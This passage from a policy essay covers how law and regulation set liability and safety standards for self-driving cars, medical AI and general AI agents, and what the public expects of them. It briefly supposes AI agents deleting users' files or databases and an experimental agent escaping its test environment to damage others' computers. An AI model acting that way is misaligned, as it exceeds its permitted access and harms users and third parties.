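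It is also unclear which date's knowledge counts. Suppose researchers discover a new kind of failure in 2029, two years after a company released the affected robots. Article 11 refers to knowledge when the product reached the market "or" during the period of control, so the company could argue that it only has to prove the failure was unknown in 2027. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the 2029 discovery would end the defence. That result is more sensible, because the company could have corrected the robots by then.

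Whether a manufacturer must pay compensation for an unforeseeable failure can also depend on the country. EU states generally may not make the rules stricter or more lenient, but Article 18 lets them keep existing exceptions to the development risk defence, or add new ones for specific types of product. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence. Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering, and Hungary limits it for medicines.

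### Harm that the Directive leaves out

Someone harmed by a defective product may still have no claim under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover the defective product itself, property used only for work, or data used even partly for work. Only individuals can claim, so companies cannot recover their own losses.

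The Directive also does not cover pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury or damage. An example is the fee a self-employed translator loses by missing a deadline because the robot unplugged the router. If the visitor with the broken hip misses two months of work, the Directive does cover the lost income, because it results from the injury.

These exclusions matter much more for general-purpose AI agents than for driverless cars, which mainly harm people by colliding with them. An agent that spends €3,000 on a flight when the user wanted one for €300 causes only a financial loss, which is excluded. If an agent deletes a family's photos, the family can claim the cost of restoring them, but that may be zero if a free backup exists. If it deletes a company's customer database, the company has no claim under the Directive. Discrimination and breaches of privacy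 do not by themselves give anyone a claim either. Victims may still be able to sue under other laws, such as contract or data protection law, but without the Directive's advantages.

Where the Directive does apply, national laws may not cap the manufacturer's liability, and the manufacturer cannot exclude it in the terms that users accept.

### California bans one excuse

California took a much narrower approach in Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026. The Assembly approved the final version 78 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* lists the California Federation of Labor Unions among the bill's supporters, and the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

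The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that a plaintiff blames for harm. The defendant may not argue in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It may still raise any other defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or whether someone else was partly at fault.

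If a driverless car hits a parked fire engine, its developer cannot defend against a lawsuit by arguing that the car made its own decision. The developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the decision, or that the fire crew parked dangerously. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted".

The ban probably matters most when a company argues that the software's independent choice broke the chain of causation between the company's conduct and the injury, as a stranger's deliberate act sometimes can. Even then its effect is uncertain, because the statute bans autonomy as a defence but allows evidence about causation, and a skilled lawyer could present the same facts as either one.

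AB 316 also creates no new liability. If the visitor had tripped in San Francisco, she would still have to prove negligence or a defect. American courts mostly judge designs by foreseeable harm, so the company could argue that it could not have foreseen what the robot would learn. The statute bars the defense that the robot acted by itself, but it still allows this argument about foreseeability, which recital 32 largely rejects in Europe. However, the statute applies to businesses that only use AI, such as a hospital or a delivery firm, whereas the Directive mainly covers manufacturers and sellers.

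### Adoption in Europe by December 2026

Each EU country has to write the Directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. In June, only about a third had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). By late summer, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) and twelve with draft laws. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

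Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the new law in October, the first thorough revision of German product liability since 1989, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*. At least four countries had therefore adopted the rules by early December. Others were certain or likely to be late. In late November, neither Austria nor Bulgaria had put a bill before parliament, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Bulgaria's draft would apply retroactively to products that reach the market from 9 December.

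If a country misses the deadline, a victim there generally cannot rely on the new Directive itself in a claim against a private company. The court would have to apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as that law's wording allows.

Even in countries that adopt the new rules on time, most robots and cars now in use will stay under the old ones, because the new rules apply only to products that reach the market from 9 December. The main exception is an older product that changes substantially. If a 2025 robot vacuum receives an update in 2027 that lets it climb stairs, and the manufacturer had not foreseen this in its risk assessment, the vacuum could count as a new product and fall under the new Directive.

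### The argument about a second law

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability rules. It would have helped victims sue under national negligence law. For example, if a company had broken certain duties of care, courts could have presumed that its fault caused the AI system's harmful output. Because the directive built on national law, it could have covered some losses that the product liability rules leave out. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive.

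On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to bring back the withdrawn AI liability rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to an exploding phone charger, which people call dangerous junk, not innovation. She wants a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that Europe needs less regulation and already has a full rulebook in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

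Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had also said that the AI Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the disagreement does not simply follow party lines. In the podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the non-profit Future of Life Institute names Axel Voss, a centre-right German politician, among those who see gaps in the law.

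The 2024 Directive already treats software that injures someone much like a charger that explodes, so the phone charger is a poor example of why a new law is needed. Kokalari's answer is also incomplete, because the AI Act sets duties for companies and lets regulators fine them, but those fines do not compensate victims. The Act can help a victim indirectly, since a court may presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule, but only if the product liability rules cover that kind of harm.

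Van Sparrentak's point about testing is stronger. Article 11 exempts a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. If an experimental agent escapes from a company's test environment and damages someone else's computers, the company may be able to use that exemption. A business whose computers were damaged has no claim under the Directive in any case, and would have to prove fault under national law.

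## Approval rules that set the required level of safety

Liability law applies after someone gets hurt, but approval rules apply earlier, when a regulator decides whether a system may go into use. To decide, the regulator has to know how safe the system must be, which liability statutes mostly leave to judges. The regulator's answer can matter later in court, as it does under the EU's 2024 Directive when a product breaks a mandatory safety rule.

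### How Britain chose its standard

In 2018 the British government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, to prepare the law for self-driving vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) lists the three standards they considered. A self-driving vehicle could have to be:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
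- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a fault accident
- safer overall than the average human driver

The fleet in the earlier example causes 100 injury crashes where human drivers would cause 400. It easily meets the average-driver standard, which only compares totals. A careful human would have avoided 30 of the 100 crashes, and those would presumably count against the fleet under a standard that allows no at-fault accidents, however many other crashes it prevented. The competent and careful driver standard falls between the two, because even careful people sometimes make mistakes.

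Everyone who responded to the Commissions wanted self-driving vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but they agreed on little else. The Commissions concluded that the acceptable level of safety depends on which risks the public will accept, and left the choice to ministers.

Ministers proposed the competent and careful driver as the safety standard in 2022. The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024) reports that 56% of 66 usable replies supported the proposal, 39% opposed it and 5% were neutral. None of the opponents thought it too strict. Support was 73% among organisations, which implies that only about a third of the individuals were in favour. The replies are too few to represent the public, and the percentages depend on how officials interpreted open-ended comments.

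Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle may drive itself on British roads only if the Secretary of State for Transport decides that it can do so safely and legally. The decision must give particular regard to a published set of safety principles. These principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them. The Act permits a higher standard, but the government's draft principles of June 2026 set the standard at the minimum the Act allows.

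### Is a careful driver good enough?

The government's main argument is that a careful and competent driver is safer than the average one, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. How much safer depends on how much those people drive and how often they crash. Suppose human drivers cause 400 injury crashes per 100 million miles, and impaired or distracted people drive a tenth of those miles. If they crash seven times as often as everyone else, the other drivers cause 250 crashes per 100 million miles they drive. If they crash only three times as often, the figure is 333. A fleet that causes 300 would be safer than the average driver in both cases, but safer than the careful driver only in the second.

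Ministers also fear that a stricter standard would delay vehicles that could already save lives, and would add British requirements to the international ones. Industry told them that nobody has defined or can measure a standard above careful and competent driving. This objection is weaker than it seems, because there is no agreed way to measure careful and competent driving either.

Critics who find the standard too low often cite the harm people do when driving. Changing Lanes notes that human drivers killed more than 40,000 people in the United States in 2023. That toll includes the victims of drunk and distracted drivers, whom the British benchmark excludes, so it is a stronger argument against the average-driver standard than against the British one. A better objection, which also applies to the human test in court, is that a benchmark based on human eyes and reflexes gives manufacturers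 little reason to make full use of better sensors. A second document in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) series summarises replies to a 2025 call for evidence. Several respondents said the public expects far more of these vehicles than of human drivers, and compared the vehicles to trains and aircraft.

Others doubted that vehicles as safe as careful drivers would reduce collisions. The effect depends on what they replace. If careful drivers cause 250 crashes per 100 million miles and average drivers cause 400, a fleet that matches careful drivers prevents 150 crashes over that distance when it replaces average drivers and none when it replaces careful ones. It adds crashes if its passengers would otherwise have taken the train. The Act's second aim covers this problem, but the government can only check it afterwards, in the yearly performance report the Act requires.

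The benchmark may also become outdated. Some respondents to the 2022 consultation wanted to compare self-driving vehicles with a person driving a modern car with driver-assistance features. According to figures the Department for Transport cites, cars with low-speed automatic emergency braking had 38% fewer real-world rear-end crashes than equivalent cars without it. As such features spread, a self-driving vehicle that only matches the drivers of 2024 will fall behind human drivers. Ministers can tighten the principles without a new Act, and say they may do so as the technology improves.

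One respondent argued that the "careful and competent" standard, which comes from criminal law, is "materially lower" than the civil standard for consumer products. The government replied that "careful and competent" sets a minimum for driving performance and that product safety law still applies. A car could therefore drive well enough to be authorised and still be found defective by a civil court.

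### Testing behaviour instead of counting crashes

Respondents to these consultations most often complained that nobody knew what "careful and competent" meant in practice. The June 2026 draft sets out ten principles to address this. A self-driving vehicle should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the road and the weather, and behave predictably. It should interact safely with vulnerable road users and the emergency services, stay within its design limits, and suit the territory where it drives. It should also improve road safety for all, without disproportionately increasing the risk to any group.

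That last principle addresses a weakness in the previous sections' fleet-wide comparisons, which a fleet could pass despite being worse at recognising wheelchair users. The article *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* also opposes judging vehicles by their net effect on safety alone. The draft does not explain how large an increase would be disproportionate. Disabled people have also had little say so far. None of the 65 organisations that answered the 2025 call for evidence is listed as a disability group in the Department for Transport's summary.

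The principle about territory comes closest to defining the human benchmark. Companies that compare their vehicles with people must use data representative of British drivers who follow traffic rules and are neither impaired nor distracted, so a comparison with all drivers in Phoenix would not be enough.

Some people had asked for a numerical safety standard, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The Department for Transport rejected this for now because Britain has no large self-driving fleet, crash rates vary between types of road, and some police forces' records are unreliable. Crash figures also become available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

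A small pilot would produce too few crashes to show reliably whether a fleet meets a safety benchmark. Suppose 20 cars drive 30,000 miles each in a year, or 600,000 miles in total, and the benchmark is 250 injury crashes per 100 million miles. Cars that exactly met it would cause 1.5 crashes on average, but would cause two or more about 44% of the time. Cars twice as dangerous would cause one or none about 20% of the time. A regulator who passed only fleets with fewer than two crashes would therefore fail many that met the benchmark and pass some that did not.

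Examiners can observe behaviour much sooner. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' framework to self-driving vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more exact benchmark for automated lane keeping, a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The comparison with a driving test has a limit. An examiner who watches a learner give way to cyclists for 40 minutes can assume that the learner will recognise a cyclist in a yellow raincoat the next day. Testers can't safely assume this of a trained network, because small changes in its input can change what it does. They need far more trials, and more varied ones, than they would for a person. The government reasonably believes that good behaviour in tests will lead to safer roads, but only crash data can confirm this.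 The best evidence it can cite so far is the record of Waymo's fleet in the United States.

British officials accept that they cannot test every situation, so they approve a vehicle on samples of its driving and keep the power to examine any single decision later. The Department for Transport calls the standard a "safety backstop" and intends to apply it "in every scenario" to the company responsible for the vehicle. If a car drives badly in a situation that nobody tested, the company may face sanctions. The department also expects the list of behaviours to help ministers judge individual collisions after deployment.

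### The United Nations regulation and when it takes effect

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The forum approved two parallel texts because countries regulate cars in different ways. In the European Union and Japan, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before it goes on sale. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator intervenes if something goes wrong.

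The countries in the second group use a Global Technical Regulation, which the forum established that day. Twelve parties voted for it, including the United States, China and the EU, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It binds no company until a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, explains in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) that each country is expected to start that process and must give written reasons if it decides it cannot adopt the text.

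The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, is still a draft. The United Nations (2026) notified the member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It would take effect on the day of adoption, around 30 January 2027. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA already calls both texts adopted, though it sees them as a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology. China has also published its own mandatory standard, which GlobalAutoRegs reports will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

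The UN texts use the same human benchmark as Britain, requiring a system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". They also require it to be free from unreasonable risk. This second requirement can cover dangers that no human driver presents, such as a software fault that affects every car at once, but some respondents to the British call for evidence considered it too vague to apply. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, considers the human benchmark too vague as well, and thinks it needs objective criteria before manufacturers can certify that they have met it.

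The regulations contain few fixed tests. A co-chair of the group that drafted them explained that they rely more on three other things, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

- A safety management system is the manufacturer's organised way of finding and reducing risks throughout a product's life. Auditors check it.
- A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
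- Monitoring in service means that the manufacturer keeps watching the vehicles on the road and reports problems.

In its approval rules for fully automated vehicles, the European Union explains that the systems are so complex that manufacturers have to supplement the tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime. A braking test can show that a car stops within 40 metres, but no affordable set of tests covers everything that can happen at a busy junction.

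### From a claim to its evidence

Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes a safety case as claims, arguments and supporting evidence that the relevant authority can review. If a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, for example, its broadest claim is that they pose no unreasonable risk there. That claim depends on many narrower ones, such as that the taxis respond correctly to police officers directing traffic.

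| Step | What the company submits |
|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi moves off against an officer's hand signal less than once in 1,000 encounters |
| Why that is safe enough | In a study of filmed junctions, careful drivers did so about once in 500 encounters |
| Evidence | No such error in 3,000 simulated and staged encounters |
| Operating limit | No driving near planned road closures at night, because the tests included few night scenes |
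| Monitoring | Staff review every real encounter, and three errors in a month suspend driving near closures |

If the company sees no errors in 3,000 independent trials, it can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below one in 1,000. Under the monitoring rule, this claim is then checked against the fleet's errors on the road. If the fleet meets 500 officers a month and the true rate is one error in 1,000 encounters, it will make three or more errors in only about 1.4% of months, so three errors in a month would be a good reason to stop believing the claim.

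A reviewer should ask how the company obtained its evidence. If 2,900 of the encounters took place in a simulator, confidence in the result depends heavily on whether simulated officers gesture like real ones. The 100 staged encounters alone would support only the claim that the error rate is below 3%. The UN rules therefore include an evaluation of the test methods as well as the results. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a UN task force on exchanging information about driving scenarios is due to hold its first meeting on 17 December 2026. Such exchanges could help regulators notice when one company has never tested a situation in which another company's cars have failed.

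### Control of the process

Even a good safety case cannot guarantee that a driverless taxi will obey an officer every time. The rules require the manufacturer to compensate for its limited control over the taxi's behaviour by choosing the tests, setting the operating limits, monitoring the fleet and correcting what goes wrong.

The rules also stop manufacturers from giving up more control than they need to. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that the UN framework assumes the software will not change how it drives by learning in the vehicle. Manufacturers can still retrain it centrally, as Waymo does.

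After deployment, manufacturers must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required, and submit safety data every year. Reportable events include collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the operating limits. The vehicles must record what the system does, and someone must be able to switch the system off remotely and keep it off until it has permission to run again. Sandhu and colleagues add that the safety management duties also cover suppliers and software developers, and that a car maker is still responsible for a driving system it buys.

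Under this approach, a company that cannot show how its cars behave in snow has to keep them out of the snow until it can. The required level of safety stays the same, and the company's inability to predict how its cars will behave limits where it can sell them. That seems a better response to reduced control than a lower standard, because the manufacturer bears the consequences of the uncertainty and can reduce it with further tests.

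The value of a safety case depends largely on who checks it. Consumer Reports warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify themselves, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" unless someone independent reviews it. It also wants companies to report the miles their systems drive, since crash counts mean little without them. Some British respondents raised a similar objection, comparing reliance on manufacturers' safety cases unfavourably with driver licensing and medicines regulation. Approval by an authority helps but does not remove the problem, because countries that use UN Regulations recognise each other's approvals, so a company could apply to whichever authority is easiest to persuade. Britain plans to require its own authorisation as well as type approval, which would give it a second check.

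Experts are still negotiating how manufacturers should recognise an unreasonable risk once the vehicles are in use. In May 2026 the engineering body SAE proposed that a performance problem should count only if its frequency and severity make the risk unreasonable within the system's operating limits, in a document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes another proposal, under which events could also count if they fall "beyond expected variability". Both proposals suit trained systems, which will always make some mistakes. But the manufacturer helps to decide what variability to expect. If it predicts 30 misread hand signals a year in its safety case, the twenty-fifth will look normal, even if retraining could have prevented most of them. A regulator should therefore ask both whether the fleet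 exceeds the predicted number and whether the manufacturer could cheaply reduce it.

### Approving changes to medical AI in advance

Vehicle regulators approve a fixed version of the software and review it again when it changes significantly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, normally requires a new application before a manufacturer makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under that rule, a developer who expects to retrain software often would have to either apply constantly or let the product become outdated, so the FDA also has an alternative.

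In 2022 Congress explicitly allowed the FDA to approve some changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan should include a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the protocol.

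Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. It finds 90% of bleeds and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. The plan might let the company retrain the software on images from new scanners, as long as each new version does at least as well on both measures, for every type of scanner, on test images that were not used for training. If a version finds 93% of bleeds overall but only 84% on one type of scanner, the company may not release it under the plan. The company also may not use the plan to make the software look for tumours, because that would change the purpose the FDA approved.

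The agency approves the kinds of change, the method of making them and the results that a new version has to achieve, so it does not need to foresee what the retrained network will do with each scan. The guidance also covers changes that the software makes automatically and versions that differ from one hospital to another. The UN vehicle rules would not allow a car to change in these ways on the road. This may be partly because a doctor can often check a scan again, while a car has to act within a second or so.

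A poor protocol could still let the product deteriorate. If the test set contains 200 scans with bleeds, a version that actually finds 88% of bleeds will score at least 90% by luck about 22% of the time. A company that kept retraining until a version passed would eventually release one like this. The protocol therefore needs enough test images, limits on how often the company can reuse them, and checks on results in hospitals after each update.

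### An agent with no fixed task

These methods all start from a stated use, such as driving taxi passengers in a certain city or looking for bleeds in scans. A general-purpose AI agent may book a flight, rewrite a contract and delete old files on the same day, so an approval authority could not easily state what use it was approving.

The first difficulty is finding a human benchmark. Careful and competent driving has a test, a rulebook and examiners, but an AI agent would need a separate benchmark for each kind of work, such as a careful travel agent or a competent lawyer. Some of its work, such as reading 10,000 emails in a minute and answering them, has no human counterpart.

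Operating limits are also hard to set, because users state their requests in ordinary language and the agent can combine its tools in many ways. An agent with 20 tools that takes five steps can use them in 3.2 million different sequences, before counting what it does with each tool. The developer may not know in advance which sequences are dangerous. A safety case could report an error rate for 3,000 test tasks without showing that those tasks resembled what users would ask for.

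Updates cause a further problem for an FDA-style plan. The scan software does one task, so testers can check whether retraining has made it worse at that task. But in the experiments by Betley and colleagues, training models on insecure code also changed how they answered unrelated questions. A plan that allowed a developer to improve an agent's coding ability, and required tests only of that ability, would have missed this change. The developer would have to retest everything the agent might do, and no complete list of those things exists.

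Regulators could approve particular uses instead of the whole agent. An airline might ask to let an agent refund tickets of up to €200, with access only to the booking system. The airline could then count wrong refunds, compare the error rate with that of its human staff, and stop the agent if the rate rose. The payment system would block larger refunds whatever the agent decided, much as Waymo's separate safety layer blocks some of the paths its driving software proposes.

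Limiting the agent to a defined set of tasks would make approval feasible, but it would also remove some of the generality that makes the agent useful. For an agent with open access to a user's computer, regulators could still require the developer to have a safety management system, report incidents and be able to withdraw a bad update. But without a defined set of tasks, neither the developer nor the regulator could show that the agent met a particular level of safety.

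## What the public expects of machines that decide

British ministers and European judges have to consider the public when they decide how safe a system must be. Researchers have tried to find out what people expect, mostly through surveys and hypothetical crashes. Most people want a self-driving car to be safer than a human driver, but how much safer depends heavily on how the question is asked.

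### How many times safer?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, showed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin a series of death rates, from one death a year per 1,000 people to one per 10 million, rather than asking them to name a number. About half the respondents judged these rates for ordinary cars and the rest for self-driving ones. According to Insurance Journal (2018), they could rate the risk as never acceptable, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully acceptable.

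The researchers then estimated and compared the death rates that a given share of each group would accept. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as ordinary cars to be equally acceptable. In *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and got a similar result. The table shows the yearly deaths per 100,000 people that half of the respondents would accept.

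| Country | Actual road deaths | Acceptable with human drivers | Acceptable with self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.8 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| South Korea | 8.5 | 1.0 | 0.22 |

People demanded a smaller safety advantage for injuries. Self-driving cars had to be 2.4 times as safe as human drivers in China and 4 times as safe in South Korea. The fleet in the earlier example, which is four times as safe, would easily meet the requirement in China and only just meet it in South Korea.

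The acceptable rates are hard to take literally. To satisfy half of the Chinese respondents, human driving would have to be about 90 times safer than it was, yet people in China travel by road every day. Liu and colleagues explain that people tolerate more risk than they call acceptable because they need cars. The comparison between human-driven and self-driving cars is more useful, since a general reluctance to call any death acceptable would affect the answers about both.

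Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,745 Americans. About half used a slider to show what share of the average driver's accidents a self-driving taxi would have to avoid before they would ride in it. Only 11% of this group would ride in one that avoided 10% of those accidents. The others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver and were less demanding at the higher safety levels.

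In a later study of 1,925 online workers, participants on average wanted a self-driving taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers and a human taxi driver to be safer than 68%.

These two scales measure different things. A car that avoids 79% of the average driver's accidents would have 84 crashes where average drivers have 400, but a car that is safer than 79% of drivers might have 200 if most drivers' records are fairly similar. Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first study answered as if they had been asked what share of drivers the car should be safer than. Its figures may therefore overstate how much safety the public demands.

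The answers still matter in deciding when to launch. The research organisation RAND estimated that allowing self-driving cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. But an early launch would save fewer lives than that if few people were willing to ride in the cars.

### Why people want more than human safety

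One explanation is that people compare the car with themselves. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that a car slightly safer than the average driver offers nothing to someone who drives much better than average, and most people think they do. In a second nationally representative survey by Shariff and colleagues, half of the 896 respondents ranked themselves above at least 76% of drivers. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, found that most American drivers wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be. They wanted this before riding in the cars, buying one, or even allowing them on public roads.

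Drunk and reckless drivers cause far more than their share of accidents, so most people can have fewer accidents than average, even though most cannot rank in the top quarter. A sober, attentive driver therefore has a good reason to reject a car that is only as safe as the average driver. The British benchmark partly meets this objection because it is stricter than the average.

An experiment casts doubt on how much people's self-image explains the safety they demand of self-driving cars. Shariff and colleagues told half of their online workers that people tend to overrate themselves, giving driving as one example. Those workers ranked themselves at the 61st percentile on average, compared with the 73rd in the other group. They also demanded less of human taxi drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not detectably change. The link between self-image and demands in the earlier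 surveys may partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers on every slider.

Distrust of the machine seems to matter more than pride in one's own driving. Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride exactly as safe as one with an average driver. The students were less willing to accept the risk if the taxi drove itself, and lower trust explained the difference better than fear did. Since 207 of them had no driving experience, pride can hardly have been the main reason. Research reviewed by Shariff and colleagues suggests that people trust a computer's decisions less when they feel less control over them, so passengers may want extra safety in return for giving up the steering wheel.

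People also react strongly when something meant to protect them hurts them. In one study that Shariff and colleagues describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. They accepted about twice the total risk to avoid that small chance. A self-driving car faces the same reaction if its manufacturer sells it as a safety device and it causes a crash that a person would have avoided.

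Shariff and colleagues treat such reactions as biases that could delay a life-saving technology, but some caution is reasonable. A researcher can state in a survey that the car is 10% safer, but on the road nobody knows this until the cars have driven an enormous distance. Someone who doubts the figure, or the company that supplies it, has good reason to ask for a safety margin.

### What "careful and competent" means to the British public

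Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports two surveys by the consultancy DG Cities that are directly relevant to the British standard. In December 2024, DG Cities asked a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK whether they would use a self-driving vehicle at different levels of safety.

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use the vehicle |
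|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

At the legal minimum, then, most people would stay out of the vehicle or were unsure, but they would not necessarily ban it. In February 2025, DG Cities asked about support for introducing such vehicles widely. Support almost doubled with a promised 10% reduction in deaths and serious injuries, compared with no reduction.

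Many respondents did not know how dangerous the roads already are. On average they guessed that 11,402 people were killed or seriously injured on them in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. A 10% reduction would spare almost 3,000 people, but someone who believed the average guess would think it spared about 1,100. Suraci wants to use this gap to win support for the technology, so DG Cities is not neutral. The finding is still a good reason to inform people before asking what they want.

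The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) tried to do that. DG Cities and two other firms ran six workshops for it with 84 people in total, two each for people from Leicester, Stirling and the area around Acle, a Norfolk village. Drivers and non-drivers met separately. Participants questioned an expert, looked at casualty figures and discussed how a careful and competent driver would handle situations such as a child in the road.

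The participants mostly described a careful and competent driver by behaviour rather than crash rates. They said such a driver anticipates hazards, follows the rules, considers other people and adjusts to the conditions. Some rural drivers thought "careful" referred to attitude and "competent" to knowledge and rule-following. People in Leicester talked more about pedestrians, while those from rural Norfolk mentioned horses, farm machinery and reversing along single-track lanes. Some participants wanted to add "considerate" or "experienced", and others preferred "safe" to "careful" because it sounded easier to measure.

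Participants disagreed about how many drivers are "careful and competent". Some non-drivers in Stirling thought the phrase should mean the top 5% of drivers, while others thought half of all drivers qualified. Most drivers in all three places believed that the majority of people on the road were careful and competent. None of the non-drivers in Leicester agreed, and they described impatient drivers and frequent crashes near their homes.

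The share of participants who called the "careful and competent driver" benchmark reasonable rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. The organisers had shown a graph that placed this driver well above the average one, and people accepted the benchmark only once they understood it that way. The workshop report equates the careful and competent driver with the very best drivers. But the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes the benchmark as the legal test of whether a human is driving safely, which suggests a level that every driver should reach. If regulators apply it at that lower level, they cannot count on the support the workshops found.

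Many participants also expected more of a machine than of a careful human. They thought it should see in every direction, react faster, recognise a road sign hidden by leaves or dirt, and alert other vehicles to roadworks. When they discussed crashes, they usually concluded that a careful and competent driver would have avoided the collision, despite any mitigating circumstances. One non-driver in Leicester argued instead that people allow human drivers some leniency and should give automated cars the same leniency.

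Some of the public's demands conflict. Rural non-drivers wanted the self-driving car to follow the Highway Code very closely. Rural drivers wanted it to cross road markings where safety required, understand flashed headlights and not frustrate everyone behind it by being too cautious. Some people wanted the vehicles to make no mistakes, but accepted that nobody can remove all risk while human drivers share the road. A manufacturer would have to choose between some of these demands to write a specification.

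The participants agreed much more about what evidence to trust. After the workshops, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits as the evidence they would trust most. Another 16 chose real-world crash and injury data, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. Nobody suggested that companies should set the standard or assess themselves. Participants trusted public bodies such as the Department for Transport and the driving test agency, and many distrusted anything directly from a manufacturer.

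They also wanted to watch the cars cope with difficult situations, on video or in live demonstrations, preferably on roads like their own. One driver in Leicester feared that companies would start with an excellent service and let it get worse over the years. Several groups wanted monitoring to continue after approval. Some expected to ask for less proof once the cars were familiar, as people do with aircraft.

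The workshops involved only 84 people, so they cannot show how many Britons hold any of these views, and the Department for Transport does not present them as representative. They are better evidence of people's reasons and of how quickly an explanation can change their answers.

### Who people blame when control is shared

In surveys about acceptable risk, people judge a system in advance, but after a crash they judge what happened and look for someone to blame. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) ran five experiments on imaginary crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. In most versions, one driver controls the car while a second monitors and can intervene. Either driver can be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

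When only one driver made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that driver, whether it was a person or a machine. For example, if a person was driving correctly and the car's safety system wrongly swerved into a pedestrian, participants mostly blamed the car.

When both drivers failed, however, with the main driver heading for the pedestrian and the backup doing nothing, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points in the first two experiments, 11 points when the story looked like a newspaper report, and less than 3 points in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The effect is consistent in direction but may be small among the general public.

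Removing the human driver has a larger effect. In the second experiment, the machine scored 76 when it drove alone, 60 when it drove with a human backup, and 49 when it was the backup itself. Adding a human backup therefore lowered the machine's score by 16 points, although the machine had made the same mistake. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a human in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs blame for a system they barely control.

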